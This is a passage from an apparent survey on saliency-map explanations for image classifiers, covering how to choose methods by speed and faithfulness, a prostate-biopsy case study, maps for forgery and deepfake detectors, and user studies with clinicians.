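A user choosing between methods needs to know how long each one takes and how well it does in a faithfulness test on the classifier in question, because a method that does well may take minutes per image and one that takes milliseconds may fail. Setting the requirements before looking at any maps also helps, because users may otherwise be tempted to pick the map that looks best.

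### A selection procedure

1. Decide what the map must show. A map offered as the reason for the label "malignant" has to be class-specific. To show evidence against a label, the method has to keep negative values, and to trace a small lesion it needs a finer grid than 7 by 7.
2. List the access available. If an online service returns only scores, the main options are masking methods and explainer networks trained on those scores.
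3. Set limits on time and memory per image. In the timings that *Fusion-CAM* (2026) reports, a limit of half a second would allow Grad-CAM (0.023 seconds on average) and just allow Group-CAM (0.479), but rule out Score-CAM (3.378).
4. Choose a faithfulness test and a pass mark, such as a minimum lead over random order.
5. Time and test the remaining methods on a sample of the classifier's own images, and drop every method that a rival beats.

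For the last step, *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) gives the usual rule that one method dominates another if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one.

Figures from *PhaseWin* (2026) illustrate this. The paper replaces greedy search over image regions with a method that needs less computation, and tests it on object detectors, which draw labelled boxes around objects. PhaseWin-50 and PhaseWin-100 are two settings of this method. Higher insertion scores are better.

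| Method | Passes, COCO | Insertion, COCO | Passes, rare objects | Insertion, rare objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1 forward, 1 partial backward | 0.076 | 1 forward, 1 partial backward | 0.029 |
| PhaseWin-50 | 428 | 0.180 | 348 | 0.079 |
| PhaseWin-100 | 2,160 | 0.216 | 1,509 | 0.094 |
| RISE | 5,000 | 0.154 | 5,000 | 0.070 |
| Greedy search | 10,100 | 0.210 | 10,100 | 0.116 |

PhaseWin-50 dominates RISE on both sets of pictures. PhaseWin-100 dominates greedy search on COCO but not on the rare objects, where greedy search scores highest and stays on the list for anyone who has time for 10,100 passes. Grad-CAM stays on the list for both sets only because it takes the least compute, so the procedure also needs a minimum score.

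Comparing methods on more measures usually rules out fewer of them, since a method that leads on any one measure can't be dominated. *Human-Centered Explainable AI for TinyML Edge Devices* (2026) compared class activation methods for very small devices on fidelity, stability and deployment cost, under three profiles. Plain CAM was undominated under all three because it had the lowest deployment cost, but the other undominated methods varied with the profile.

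A user can also combine a fast method with a slow one. *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues, 2026) suggests, as a direction for research, using gradients by default and masking only when the gradient map seems unreliable. If a gradient map takes 0.03 seconds, a masking map takes 10 seconds and 5% of images need both, the average is 0.53 seconds per image. A user would still have to show that the warning sign, such as a map that changes under faint noise, identifies the maps that are wrong.

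### Replacing occlusion in a prostate cancer detector

In *Beyond Occlusion* (2025), Krebs, Obdržálek and colleagues chose a saliency method to fit a time budget in a working system that detects cancer in scanned slides of biopsy tissue. The system cuts each slide into overlapping tiles 512 pixels wide, and a network built on VGG-16 predicts whether the middle of each tile contains cancer.

Gallo, Krajňanský and colleagues (2023), in *Shedding light on the black box of a neural network*, made the system's existing maps by occlusion, moving a black 55-pixel square over each tile in steps of 25 pixels. This took 400 forward passes per tile and 30 to 90 minutes per slide. Krebs and colleagues looked for a replacement among methods that need only a single pass, and timed them on one slide of 1,499 tiles.

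| Method | Time per tile | Time for the slide | Graphics memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAM | 0.04 s | 0.99 min | 1,084 MB |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.08 s | 2.19 min | 1,578 MB |
| HiResCAM | 0.08 s | 2.20 min | 1,578 MB |
| Relevance propagation | 0.11 s | 2.98 min | 2,476 MB |
| Occlusion | 1.06 s | 26.87 min | 36,308 MB |

HiResCAM was about 12 times as fast as occlusion and used 1/23 as much memory. If the benchmark kept the earlier setting of 400 masked copies, occlusion took far less time than 400 separate passes would. The graphics card probably processed many copies at once, which would also explain occlusion's 36 gigabytes of memory use.

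CAM and HiResCAM give the same map on ResNet-50, apart from scale. Their maps differ on this network because it passes on each channel's maximum instead of its average. Suppose a channel has a weight of 1 and activations of 5 and 4.8 in two cells. Only the 5 affects the score, so HiResCAM gives the cells values of 5 and 0, while CAM gives them 5 and 4.8. If both cells contain cancerous glands, CAM marks both and HiResCAM misses one.

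### Why the speed-up is 12 times in one place and 40 in another

After the switch to HiResCAM, the time to map all 87 test slides fell from 3.3 days to 2 hours, a factor of about 40. The paper doesn't explain why the factor is so much larger than 12. Larger slides can't be the reason, because extra tiles slow both methods by the same factor.

At the benchmark's speeds, occlusion would process about 3,050 tiles per slide in 3.3 days, and HiResCAM about 940 per slide in 2 hours. Both methods ran on the same slides, so at least one must have run at a different speed outside the benchmark. One known difference is that the 2 hours came from the group's own HiResCAM code, whereas the benchmark used a public library. HiResCAM uses little memory, so several copies could also have run on one card. The old figure may come from slower hardware or software.

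The factor of 12 is therefore the better estimate of the speed-up from changing the method. The factor of 40 came from changing this group's whole set-up, so another hospital shouldn't expect as much from the method alone.

### Was HiResCAM the right choice?

Krebs and colleagues tested faithfulness with ROAD, which removes pixels and fills the gaps from neighbouring ones. With between 10% and 50% of the pixels removed, CAM, Grad-CAM++ and HiResCAM were all more faithful than occlusion, which in turn was more faithful than relevance propagation. The three class activation methods were also faster than occlusion and used less memory, so this evidence favours them over occlusion.

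The case for HiResCAM over CAM is weaker. CAM took half the time and did better on ROAD when larger shares of the pixels were removed. HiResCAM put more of its heat inside the pathologist's outlines of the cancer and agreed better with the occlusion maps, but neither result measures faithfulness. For speed and faithfulness alone, HiResCAM is worth considering only if it does better than CAM when the first pixels are removed.

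Krebs and colleagues used agreement with occlusion as a measure of usefulness because Gallo and colleagues had found that occlusion maps make sense to a pathologist. In a sample of 646 strongly marked points, 98% fell on one of seven recognisable tissue patterns. But the researchers had identified those patterns by studying occlusion maps, so some of the agreement was to be expected. Occlusion also had the worst deletion score of the seven methods compared, although its insertion score was close to the best. If the new maps are more faithful than occlusion maps, scoring them by their resemblance to occlusion penalises them for being more faithful.

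Krebs and colleagues also left out a strong candidate, deep Taylor decomposition (a form of relevance propagation), because they considered only methods that the earlier study had not tested. In that study, it beat occlusion on deletion (0.089 against 0.166, where lower is better), insertion (0.852 against 0.837) and the share of strongly marked pixels inside the cancer (0.606 against 0.542), so it may already have been a good replacement.

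One pathologist, Rudolf Nenutil, reviewed the CAM and HiResCAM maps for all 87 slides without seeing the occlusion maps. He found that both methods picked up the patterns typical of cancer and that CAM also picked up those of healthy tissue. He also reported many more false positives from HiResCAM, which the group later chose. Nenutil co-authored the earlier study, so his opinion is not an independent check on its catalogue of patterns.

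A false positive here is a bright spot on healthy tissue, and it may be faithful, meaning that the classifier did use that tissue. In the earlier sample, about 30% of the points that occlusion marked as evidence for cancer lay outside the cancer, some of them on small blood vessels that look like cancerous glands. HiResCAM may show more of the classifier's real mistakes, or it may mark tissue that hardly affects the score. Hiding those spots and rerunning the classifier would help settle this, but the study doesn't report such a test.

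Krebs and colleagues compared the methods on one classifier, using slides from ten patients at one hospital. Kuturin and colleagues found the opposite ranking on a detector of AI-generated images, where occlusion beat faster maps. Other users can follow Krebs and colleagues' comparison procedure, but they should measure the ranking again on their own classifier.

### Timing methods fairly

All methods should run on the same machine, with the same images, target class, numerical precision and batch size (the number of images processed at once). *READ* (2026), which explains video classifiers, describes an easily copied protocol. The protocol uses one graphics card and a batch size of one, runs every method for a given network in the same process, and measures the run time on each clip five times after a warm-up.

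The warm-up matters because the first run often includes time for loading software. Krebs and colleagues report that CAM takes 0.04 ± 0.04 seconds per tile, while the other methods' times hardly vary. If the ± 0.04 is a standard deviation, a single delay of about 1.5 seconds on the first tile would explain it. Such a delay adds almost nothing to the average over 1,499 tiles, but over ten tiles it would make CAM look nearly five times slower than it is.

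A timing comparison should include the forward pass that classifies the image for every method or for none. In the prostate benchmark, occlusion took about 13 times as long per tile as HiResCAM with that pass included. If the pass takes 0.04 seconds, excluding it leaves 1.02 seconds for occlusion and 0.04 seconds for HiResCAM, a ratio of about 25.

Batch size can affect which method is faster. *FAME* (2026) ran all methods one image at a time because some of the existing programs couldn't do otherwise, and noted that its own method would be faster in batches. The time for a single image matters most to a doctor waiting for one result, while someone processing an archive needs to know how many images a method can handle per hour at the largest batch that fits in memory. Timings also depend on the code. *READ* includes two versions of its method that produce identical maps at different speeds.

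Pass counts are a useful check on measured times. In *Does Explainability Transfer?*, Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) timed 13 methods on eight networks with 1,000 ImageNet pictures. The table gives their times, averaged over all eight networks, and one of their faithfulness scores, the correlation between the map's values for groups of pixels and the change in the output when those pixels are removed.

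| Method | Milliseconds per map | Faithfulness, ResNet-50 | Faithfulness, ViT-Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 21 | 0.107 | −0.034 |
| Grad-CAM | 27 | 0.229 | 0.013 |
| Plain gradient | 32 | 0.138 | −0.050 |
| Integrated gradients | 480 | 0.035 | 0.016 |
| RISE | 670 | 0.170 | 0.089 |
| LIME | 1,488 | 0.015 | −0.051 |
| Occlusion | 11,011 | 0.160 | 0.079 |

In this table, SmoothGrad is faster than a single gradient, which shouldn't happen because it averages several gradients. The cause could be a missing warm-up run or a timer that stopped before the graphics card had finished. Differences of a few milliseconds therefore mean little, but the gap between Grad-CAM and occlusion is far too large for such errors to explain.

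Nishankar and colleagues conclude that the slow masking methods bring little practical gain, but they base this on the pointing game, a localisation score on which a random point succeeds about 60% of the time. On the faithfulness score in the table, Grad-CAM does better than every slower method on ResNet-50, but RISE does better than Grad-CAM on five of the eight networks, including ViT-Base. The differences between methods narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.055). The study therefore does not settle whether the extra time improves faithfulness.

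Users shouldn't borrow a ranking of methods from another network. The average correlation between two networks' pointing-game rankings was 0.35, where 1 would mean identical rankings, and between ResNet-50 and EfficientViT-B2 it was 0.17. A method can also fail on a new design. On MaxViT-S, a transformer that mixes information across the whole image, Grad-CAM++ produced no usable map for 78 of 100 pictures.

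### The families side by side

The table can help with the first three steps of the procedure. Resolutions are for an image 224 pixels wide, and pass counts exclude the pass that classifies the image.

| Family | Extra passes | Access needed | Resolution | Class-specific | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation statistics (SMOE Scale, Eigen-CAM) | None | Activations | 7 to 112 cells wide | No | Marks strong activity that may not affect the class |
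| CAM | None | Activations and final weights | 7 cells on ResNet-50 | Yes | Needs a pooling layer followed by one linear layer |
| Gradient-based class activation (Grad-CAM, HiResCAM) | 1 partial backward | Activations and gradients | Usually 7 to 14 cells | Yes | Coarse blobs; averaging can highlight evidence against the class |
| Score-CAM | 1 forward per channel | Activations and scores | 7 cells on ResNet-50 | Yes | Slow; a weaker rival class can raise a channel's weight |
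| Plain gradient | 1 backward | Gradients | Pixels | Weakly | Noise and saturation |
| SmoothGrad, integrated gradients | About 15 to 300 forward and backward | Gradients | Pixels | Yes | Result depends on the noise level or baseline |
| Relevance propagation | 1 modified backward | Every layer | Pixels | Depends on the rules | Loses or inflates relevance at layers without a suitable rule |
| Attention rollout | None | Attention weights | 14 patches on ViT-Base | No | Ignores the content that attention passes on |
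| Masking (occlusion, LIME, RISE) | 49 to 8,000 or more forward | Scores only | Size of the masks | Yes | Misses redundant evidence; altered images look unfamiliar |
| Explainer network | 1 run of a second network, after training | Scores or gradients during training | Set by its design | Usually | Outlines objects; goes out of date when the classifier changes |

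## Explaining detectors of forged and generated images

Detectors of forged and generated images are harder to explain than most classifiers. A dog classifier responds to an object in one part of the picture, but an image generator may leave a faint pattern in the noise or texture of the whole frame, so no single region holds the evidence. Removal tests are also less reliable, because a detector of edited images may respond to the blurred or blackened patch as an edit. In an ordinary photograph, a generative model could fill the gap with realistic content, but Kuturin and colleagues point out that with these detectors, doing so would add the kind of trace they are built to detect.

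A forensic detector can also learn to rely on features unrelated to whether an image is genuine. Common training datasets store genuine photographs as JPEG files and generated images as PNG files, so a detector can score well on them by recognising the format alone.

### A detector that learned the file format

Marketplaces approve refunds based on customers' photographs, and a marketplace that rejects a photograph as fake has to justify the decision if the customer appeals. In a July 2026 preprint that has not been peer-reviewed, Kuturin and colleagues built a detector for fake refund photographs and asked whether a saliency map could serve as evidence alongside its result.

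The dataset contained 186,527 images: 169,751 genuine review photographs, which the marketplace had stored as WebP, and 16,776 fakes from ten image generators, stored as JPEG. No product appeared in both the training and the test images. The detector uses a pretrained vision transformer with fixed weights to turn each picture into a list of features. A small trained network then classifies the picture as genuine or fake from these features and 44 hand-designed measurements of noise and frequency.

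The detector scored 0.9999 for area under the precision–recall curve. A perfect detector would score 1, and guessing would score about 0.09 because 9% of the test images were fake. When the researchers saved the fake test images as WebP, like the genuine photographs, the score fell to 0.7254.

To check whether the conversion had destroyed the traces of generation, they ran five public detectors on the same files. Those scores changed by at most 0.07, and some rose. This is only weak evidence that the traces survived, since none of the five scored above 0.30 to begin with. The stronger evidence is that a version of their own detector with a different pretrained network lost only 0.032. Most of the first detector's near-perfect score therefore came from recognising the format.

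A saliency map would have been a poor way to discover that the detector relied on JPEG traces. JPEG compresses a picture in blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, which leaves traces across the whole picture. The map could still be brightest on the product, and a moderator would take it as evidence about the product. The map might even be faithful, because the detector did use those pixels. The researchers found the fault by saving the files in another format and running the detector again, which takes one forward pass per image.

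### Two repairs

As a first fix, they converted the fakes in the training set to WebP and trained again. The new detector scored 0.9976 on test fakes that they had converted in the same way. On fakes in the generators' original files, its median probability of "fake" was 0.0004, and it caught only 24.7%. The marketplace's software had compressed the genuine photographs and the researchers' software had compressed the fakes, so the detector had learned to recognise the researchers' software. In a check of a few dozen files, it labelled everything that had passed through that software as fake, including genuine photographs.

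In the second repair, the researchers put both classes through the same final step, resizing each image to 1,200 pixels on its longer side and saving it as WebP at one quality setting. They switched off the 44 measurements at the same time, then did three training runs for each combination of the two changes to separate their effects. The table gives the average scores on files in their original formats.

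| Training images | With the 44 measurements | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Only the fakes converted | 0.680 | 0.716 |
| Both classes converted alike | 0.892 | 0.857 |

Converting both classes the same way raised the score by 0.176 on average. Dropping the measurements made no difference on average, because it helped when the detector could use the shortcut and hurt when it couldn't. The final detector therefore keeps the measurements, and it scores 0.892.

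The repair is incomplete, because the last conversion doesn't erase the traces of earlier ones. On the repaired data, the 44 measurements alone still scored 0.71 in a test where guessing would score 0.25. The researchers also scored 3,000 images under eight compression histories. For 33% of the images, the final detector's verdict depended on the history, compared with 59% for the detector from the first repair. An investigator who receives a forwarded copy instead of the original may therefore get a different verdict and a map that explains it.

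### Seventeen maps against a random one

Kuturin and colleagues ran their comparison of 18 maps on this final detector, using 200 edited and 60 fully generated photographs. One map was random, and they scored the other 17 by their gain over it in a removal test with blur. The 95% interval for the gain lay above zero for 12 maps on the edited photographs and for 8 on the generated ones.

Two of the seventeen are additional control maps, a blob in the centre and an edge filter, and neither beat the random map on either set. Twelve of the fifteen real methods beat the random map on the edited photographs, and the three that failed all belong to the Grad-CAM family.

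| Map | Gain over random, edited | Gain over random, generated | Time per map |
|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.177 | 0.106 | 15.0 s |
| Occlusion | 0.176 | 0.113 | 44.9 s |
| Attention rollout | 0.159 | 0.078 | 2.2 s |
| SmoothGrad | 0.128 | 0.069 | 9.2 s |
| Integrated gradients | 0.119 | 0.069 | 1.0 s |
| Pool occlusion | 0.064 | 0.066 | 0.17 s |
| Grad-CAM++ | None | None | 0.17 s |
| Edge filter | None | None | 0.30 s |
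| Central blob | None | −0.058 | 0.04 s |

Pool occlusion, the researchers' own method, removes one patch at a time at the point where the network merges all the patches into a single summary, so only the last few layers have to run again. With a limit of a quarter of a second per map, it did best on both sets of images. With a limit of three seconds, attention rollout did best. Rollout achieved 90% of occlusion's gain on the edited photographs in about a twentieth of the time, but only about 70% on the generated images.

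Rollout uses only the attention weights of the pretrained network, which stayed fixed while the researchers trained the detector. If they replaced the trained part of the detector with random numbers, the rollout map would stay the same. The map can therefore find regions where removing content lowers the score, but it can't show what the detector learned about fakes.

Blurring the central blob, where the product usually is, lowered the score less than blurring random regions did. This supports the idea that the evidence in generated images is spread out.

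Some methods failed in ways that a single score would not show. RISE ranked first on the edited photographs, yet only 5 of its 200 maps contained any positive values. It could still do well because the removal test uses only the order of the values, but a program that colours only positive values would have displayed 195 blank maps. In an earlier run, the method of Chefer and colleagues returned all-zero maps for every image because the software did not supply the attention gradients it needs, and the researchers left it out of the comparison.

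### When the detector barely reacts

The researchers had first run the same comparison on the detector from the first repair, which called 96 of 100 edited photographs real. No map beat the random one on those photographs. Two of the thirteen methods beat it on generated images, about as many as chance would produce over 26 comparisons. The researchers conclude that the ranking of methods depends on the detector. If the score hardly changes no matter which region someone blurs, no order of regions can do much better than another. A developer should therefore check that the detector responds to the images before testing maps on them.

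The final detector flagged more of the edited photographs but still classified 125 of the 200 as real. The gains on that set were therefore measured mostly on photographs whose edits the detector missed.

The methods ranked differently on localisation. In the pointing game, the edge filter's brightest point fell inside the edited region in 65.0% of photographs, compared with 60.5% for occlusion and 56.0% for the central blob. No real method that produced usable maps for all 200 photographs beat the edge filter. By contrast, a second fast method developed by the researchers beat the random map in both removal tests but overlapped less with the edited regions than the random map did.

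The edited regions are also an uncertain reference, because they mark where the researchers asked an editing tool to make a change, and the tools sometimes made changes outside them. For one generator, a median of 34.5% of the changed area lay outside the requested region, compared with 1.14% and 0.19% for two others.

A saliency map can also be misaligned with the photograph. The detector processes only a central square of each photograph, but the researchers' first analysis stretched the map over the whole frame. Correcting the alignment raised one method's overlap score from 0.398 to 0.489 without changing the map. Anyone who lays a heatmap over an uncropped photograph can make the same mistake.

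The preprint has other limits. The researchers tested the final detector with only one replacement strategy, blur, which occlusion also uses to make its map. On the earlier detector, switching from blur to an average colour moved the average result of their region-based methods from worse than random to better than random, though neither result was distinguishable from chance. All the genuine photographs came from one marketplace, and the researchers did not study whether the maps help moderators. The map they would show to moderators combines three methods and takes 12.4 seconds. They offer it to help locate edits and do not claim that it explains the verdict.

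### Maps for face-forgery detectors

Kuturin and colleagues discarded every photograph that contained a face, so their ranking may not carry over to detectors of forged faces. Gowrisankar and Thing (2023), in *An adversarial attack approach for eXplainable AI evaluation on deepfake detection models*, argue that ordinary removal tests are unsuitable for such detectors. Blanking the regions ranked most important can remove an eye or a mouth, and the detector has never been given a face without one. They also object to the pointing game, because nobody can mark in advance which parts of a face will lead a detector to classify it as fake.

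An alternative test of saliency maps leaves the face looking normal. It computes a map for a genuine face, makes barely visible changes to the forged counterpart in the area the map highlights, and measures how often the detector then mistakes the forgery for a genuine face. If the map has found an area that influences the detector, the changes should cause more mistakes.

Tsigos, Apostolidis and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Quantitative Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods for Deepfake Detection*, adapted this test for explanations of the forged face itself, which is usually what an investigator wants to understand. They divided each face into segments, altered only the one, two or three segments that the map ranked highest, and recorded how many forgeries the detector still identified. They used 1,270 images for each of the four forgery techniques in FaceForensics++, a collection of forged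 videos.

LIME did best in 11 of the 12 combinations of forgery technique and number of segments. For DeepFakes, a technique in which software replaces the whole face, the detector caught 97.8% of the unaltered forgeries. It caught 24.5% after changes to LIME's top three segments, compared with 57.1% for Grad-CAM++ and 68.6% for RISE.

Part of LIME's lead may come from the design of the test. LIME scored the same segments that the researchers then altered, while they had to average the other methods' maps over those segments. They also averaged Grad-CAM++ over all the convolutional layers instead of using only the last one, so its result is weak evidence about the usual version. The comparison didn't include randomly chosen segments as a control.

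The ranking also changed with the test. On a smaller sample, Tsigos and colleagues ran the original test of Gowrisankar and Thing, which uses the map of the genuine face. The Sobol method did best on three of the four techniques, and LIME came last on DeepFakes. The two tests measure different things, since the region that leads the detector to classify one face as genuine may not be the region that leads it to classify another as forged.

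*Improving the Perturbation-Based Explanation of Deepfake Detectors* (Tsigos, Apostolidis and Mezaris, 2025), a later paper by three of the same researchers, changes how the masking methods hide a region. It replaces the region with the matching part of a nearly identical image that the detector classifies as real. The altered copies still look like ordinary faces, which avoids the problem of grey or blurred patches. The table gives the share of forgeries that the detector still caught after changes to the top three segments (lower is better), first for the original method and then for the modified one.

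| Forgery technique | LIME | SHAP | Sobol | RISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFakes | 24.5% → 20.5% | 45.0% → 24.9% | 49.0% → 38.3% | 68.6% → 61.8% |
| Face2Face | 48.4% → 39.2% | 63.7% → 48.2% | 51.2% → 55.5% | 62.2% → 78.4% |
| FaceSwap | 55.9% → 37.8% | 54.3% → 43.0% | 57.4% → 50.6% | 73.4% → 83.0% |
| NeuralTextures | 19.7% → 5.6% | 34.4% → 12.9% | 31.3% → 15.2% | 51.3% → 32.2% |

LIME and SHAP improved on every technique, while Sobol got worse on one and RISE on two. Tsigos and colleagues argue that the test is still fair because the method alters the whole image and the test alters only a few segments. But both make the same kind of small change, so the modified maps may have an advantage in this test that they wouldn't have in another. The results also come from a single detector.

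### Heat on the eyes and mouth

Papers on face-forgery detection often present a heatmap that is bright on the eyes or mouth as proof that the detector has learned real signs of forgery. *ForensicFlow* (Romani, 2026) describes a video detector with one branch each for general appearance, fine texture and noise patterns. The detector's Grad-CAM maps are diffuse on genuine faces and concentrated around the eyes, mouth and jawline on forged ones. Romani writes that this pattern "confirms our architecture's forensic validity".

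The maps are compatible with that claim but don't confirm it. The eyes, mouth and jawline take up much of each tightly cropped face the detector receives, so many maps would overlap at least one of them. The maps also cover only the appearance branch, one of three that determine the final verdict. Grad-CAM on the last layer of that branch produces a 7 by 7 grid in which one cell can cover most of an eye, so the map can't separate a seam at the eyelid from the eye itself. Romani doesn't compare the maps with a control map or test whether altering the bright areas changes the verdict.

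Aribe (2025), in *A Hybrid Deep Learning and Forensic Approach for Robust Deepfake Detection*, gives a number in support of a similar claim. For 410 of 500 correctly detected forgeries (82%), a heatmap overlapped "meaningfully" with the manipulated region, meaning that the brightest 20% of the map had an intersection over union of at least 0.3 with that region. An image passed if either its Grad-CAM map or a separate map of noise and compression traces met this threshold. The second map comes from hand-designed features, so it may overlap with the forgery even where the classifier did not use that area.

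The threshold is also easy to reach on a cropped face. Suppose a fixed central blob covers 20% of the frame and the manipulated region is also central, so that one lies inside the other. If the region covers 40% of the frame, the intersection over union is 20/40, or 0.5. The blob would meet the threshold for any such region covering between 6% and 67% of the frame. Face swaps typically alter a large central area, so a map that doesn't depend on the image might often pass. Without a comparison against a fixed blob, the 82% can't show that the detector relies on the forged regions.

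Korchi and Waga (2026), in *Deep Learning for Deepfake Image Detection*, are more careful. They trained two detectors on the same 100,000 faces and computed Grad-CAM maps for both. On one example face, the more accurate detector's map covered the upper face broadly, while the other's was concentrated near the eyes. They caution that such maps are not causal explanations and do not show that a detector has found reliable signs of forgery. Their fake faces are also entirely computer-generated, with no separately altered part, so a map concentrated near the eyes cannot mean that the detector has found one.

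When the original of a forged face is available, as it is in FaceForensics++, a developer can directly test whether the detector relied on the forged eyes. The developer copies the original eyes into the forged image and reruns the detector, then repeats this with an equal-sized area of cheek or background. If the detector relied on the eyes, restoring them should lower the "fake" score more than restoring the other area. The comparison matters because the seam around a pasted area can leave its own trace. Kuturin and colleagues describe this kind of replacement for edited photographs.

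### Cameras and documents

Forensic classifiers are also used for tasks other than detecting fake images. Veksler, Akkaya and Uluagac (2026), in *Digital Forensic AI You Can Explain*, examined two models that identify which camera recorded a video. The models were accurate, but the regions marked as most important in the explanations varied in position and changed with the video's content.

That is a warning sign, because a camera should leave much the same traces whatever it films. If the important regions change with the scene, the model may be recognising the places or subjects each camera tended to record, and it could fail on a video of a new scene. The instability might also come from the explanation method, or from real camera traces that are easier to detect in some parts of a scene than in others. Veksler and colleagues treat the instability as a concern about forensic reliability.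 Their approach is useful because it checks explanations over many videos instead of displaying one convincing example.

Lee, Karabiyik and Rogers (2026), in *Explainable AI for Document Fraud Detection in Digital Forensics Using Patch-Aggregated SHAP*, trained a ResNet-50 on artificial identity documents made for research. They estimated SHAP values for each image and combined them into patches, keeping positive and negative contributions separate. Because a document has fixed fields, a patch can correspond to something an investigator recognises, such as the portrait or the date of birth.

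However, adding up the values in a patch can hide a conflict. If one half of the patch contributes +5 and the other half −5, the total is 0 and the patch looks irrelevant. Giving the positive and negative totals separately for each patch would avoid this. With the artificial documents, a classifier may also rely on traces of how the collection's makers produced the forged copies, and a map that highlights the portrait can't rule that out. A sensible first step would be to repeat the check that exposed the format shortcut in marketplace photographs, with genuine and forged documents printed, scanned and saved in the same way.

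### Written explanations

Some newer detectors are vision-language models, which produce written explanations. These can describe a specific flaw, such as a shadow that falls the wrong way, whereas a heatmap only shows where the flaw is. They can also describe a problem with the whole image, which is hard to show on a heatmap because the problem has no particular location.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2025) note in *So-Fake* that these detectors usually describe the image, classify it and explain the verdict in one continuous text, so a plausible explanation may still not be faithful to how the detector reached its verdict. In their own system, one component describes suspicious features of the scene, and another reports low-level traces and where they occur. If the evidence is strong and consistent, a fixed rule accepts it. Otherwise, a third component looks at the image and decides.

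On 100,000 images that included fakes from generators absent from its training data, the system reached a balanced accuracy of 72.0%, 6.4 points above the best competing system. Its separate records make it easier to see what evidence was available before the verdict, but they don't show that every reason in the final text affected the verdict. An investigator can test a written reason much as one tests a heatmap. If the text mentions a faulty shadow, the investigator can correct the shadow, run the detector again, and compare the result with that of an equally large edit elsewhere in the picture.

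## Showing maps to clinicians and other decision-makers

A faithful map may still not help the person who looks at it. Researchers test whether it helps by giving people the same task with and without the map and comparing their accuracy and time. Automated scores are a poor substitute for these tests. Müller (2024) reports in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* that scores for faithfulness and scores for overlap with the areas people consider important both tend to disagree with user studies.

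A study of AI-assisted decisions also needs a condition in which people see the AI's answer without a map. Otherwise, any improvement may come from the answer alone.

### Predicting what a network will do

In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues asked 64 people with a technical background to predict whether a network would recognise a cat or a horse in 14 photographs. For each photograph, participants saw 12 similar examples with the network's result on each. The network had recognised the animal in six of the examples, missed it in three and reported an animal that wasn't there in the other three.

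One group of participants saw the examples alone, and three other groups saw them with saliency maps, with the network's class scores, or with both. The maps came from layer-wise relevance propagation. Nobody saw a map of the photograph in question, so participants had to apply what they had learned from the examples.

Participants who saw maps predicted 60.7% of the network's results correctly, compared with 55.1% for those who did not (p = 0.045), a difference of less than one photograph in 14. Seeing the class scores made no significant difference. The network was right on only six of the 14 photographs, so someone who always predicted a mistake would have scored 57.1%. Participants expected it to be right 67.3% of the time.

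The maps did teach people which features to look for. When participants named features that the network responded to, 83.9% of those named by the map groups were things a map can highlight, such as ears, legs or fur, compared with 54.6% in the other groups, which mentioned background and colour more often. Knowing the features was apparently not enough to predict mistakes. Across all groups, participants correctly predicted the network's result for 79.4% of the photographs in which it correctly found the animal, 46.9% of those with a false detection and 36.7% of those with a missed animal. The paper's conclusion gives different figures for the two kinds of mistake, 49.2% and 43.8%, which are also below half.

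Alqaraawi and colleagues suggest several reasons. When the network misses an animal, the map shows very little, because the network found little evidence to highlight. A map also can't mark a property of the whole image, such as contrast, or show how far the score would fall if the ears were hidden.

### When maps help and when they mislead

Müller reviewed 68 user studies from 52 publications found in a February 2024 search. Of the 47 studies that included a condition without maps, 55% reported a benefit from maps, 30% a disadvantage and 70% no effect. One study could report all three for different conditions or measures, so these figures aren't success rates.

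Whether maps helped people depended more on the task than on the saliency method. Maps were most consistently useful to people checking the AI for a bias, such as reliance on an irrelevant feature. People who had to classify the images themselves rarely benefited, and when they did, the AI was usually right. Maps shown as feedback during training also helped people learn to distinguish similar categories, such as bird species. Only about 9% of the studies used experts in the subject of the images, and maps usually didn't improve experts' classification of medical or sonar images.

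Image quality and content may matter too, but there is less evidence about them. In one study, people had to name what a photograph showed after seeing only the parts that a saliency method had ranked highest. This was easy when a single, localised object defined the class, but harder when the class depended on relations between objects or on the whole scene.

The evidence about absent targets comes from Sayres, Taly and colleagues (2019), in *Using a Deep Learning Algorithm and Integrated Gradients Explanation to Assist Grading*. Ten ophthalmologists graded diabetic eye disease in 1,796 retinal photographs without assistance, with the AI's predicted grades, or with the predicted grades and a heatmap. The table shows how well they detected moderate or worse disease.

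| Condition | Diseased eyes detected | Other eyes correctly cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor alone | 79.4% | 96.6% |
| With the AI's grades | 87.5% | 96.1% |
| With grades and heatmap | 88.7% | 95.5% |

Most of the gain came from the grades. Grades with heatmaps improved accuracy for patients with the disease but reduced it for patients without it (p = 0.006). The last column hardly shows this harm, perhaps because it includes only errors that cross the line into moderate disease and leaves out cases where a doctor grades a healthy eye as mildly diseased.

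If the software scales each saliency map to its own maximum, the map of a healthy eye will still have a bright spot, even though there is no lesion to highlight. A doctor may then look for disease there. Similarly, a marketplace moderator may look for signs of fakery in the part of a genuine photograph that the map highlights.

### Recent studies with doctors

Clinicians often like heatmaps. In the interview study *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, one radiologist said the heatmap boosted their confidence "because I can see what it saw". But in *Exploring clinician interpretability of AI decision support systems for surgical anatomy recognition*, surgeons gave the saliency map the lowest average score of the explanations they rated. One complained that it didn't show whether the AI was confident.

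*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. Methods that highlight image regions often improved clinicians' opinions, but their effect on decisions was less clear. The review treats any study with fewer than ten clinicians as having a high risk of bias, which would include the next two studies.

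Djoumessi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *An inherently interpretable AI model improves screening speed and accuracy*, built a network that produces the map in its forward pass. It scores small, overlapping patches of a retinal photograph and averages the scores to reach its answer, so the map shows exactly what each patch contributes. Six ophthalmologists looked for early diabetic eye disease in sets of 60 photographs. They worked without AI, with the AI's answer and confidence, or with both of these plus boxes around the highest-scoring patches. The reported improvements are 17.5% in accuracy on mild disease and about 25% in screening time.

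Three of the six readers co-wrote the paper. Two-thirds of the photographs showed disease, compared with 27% in the network's training data, so the study is less informative about false alarms than about missed disease.

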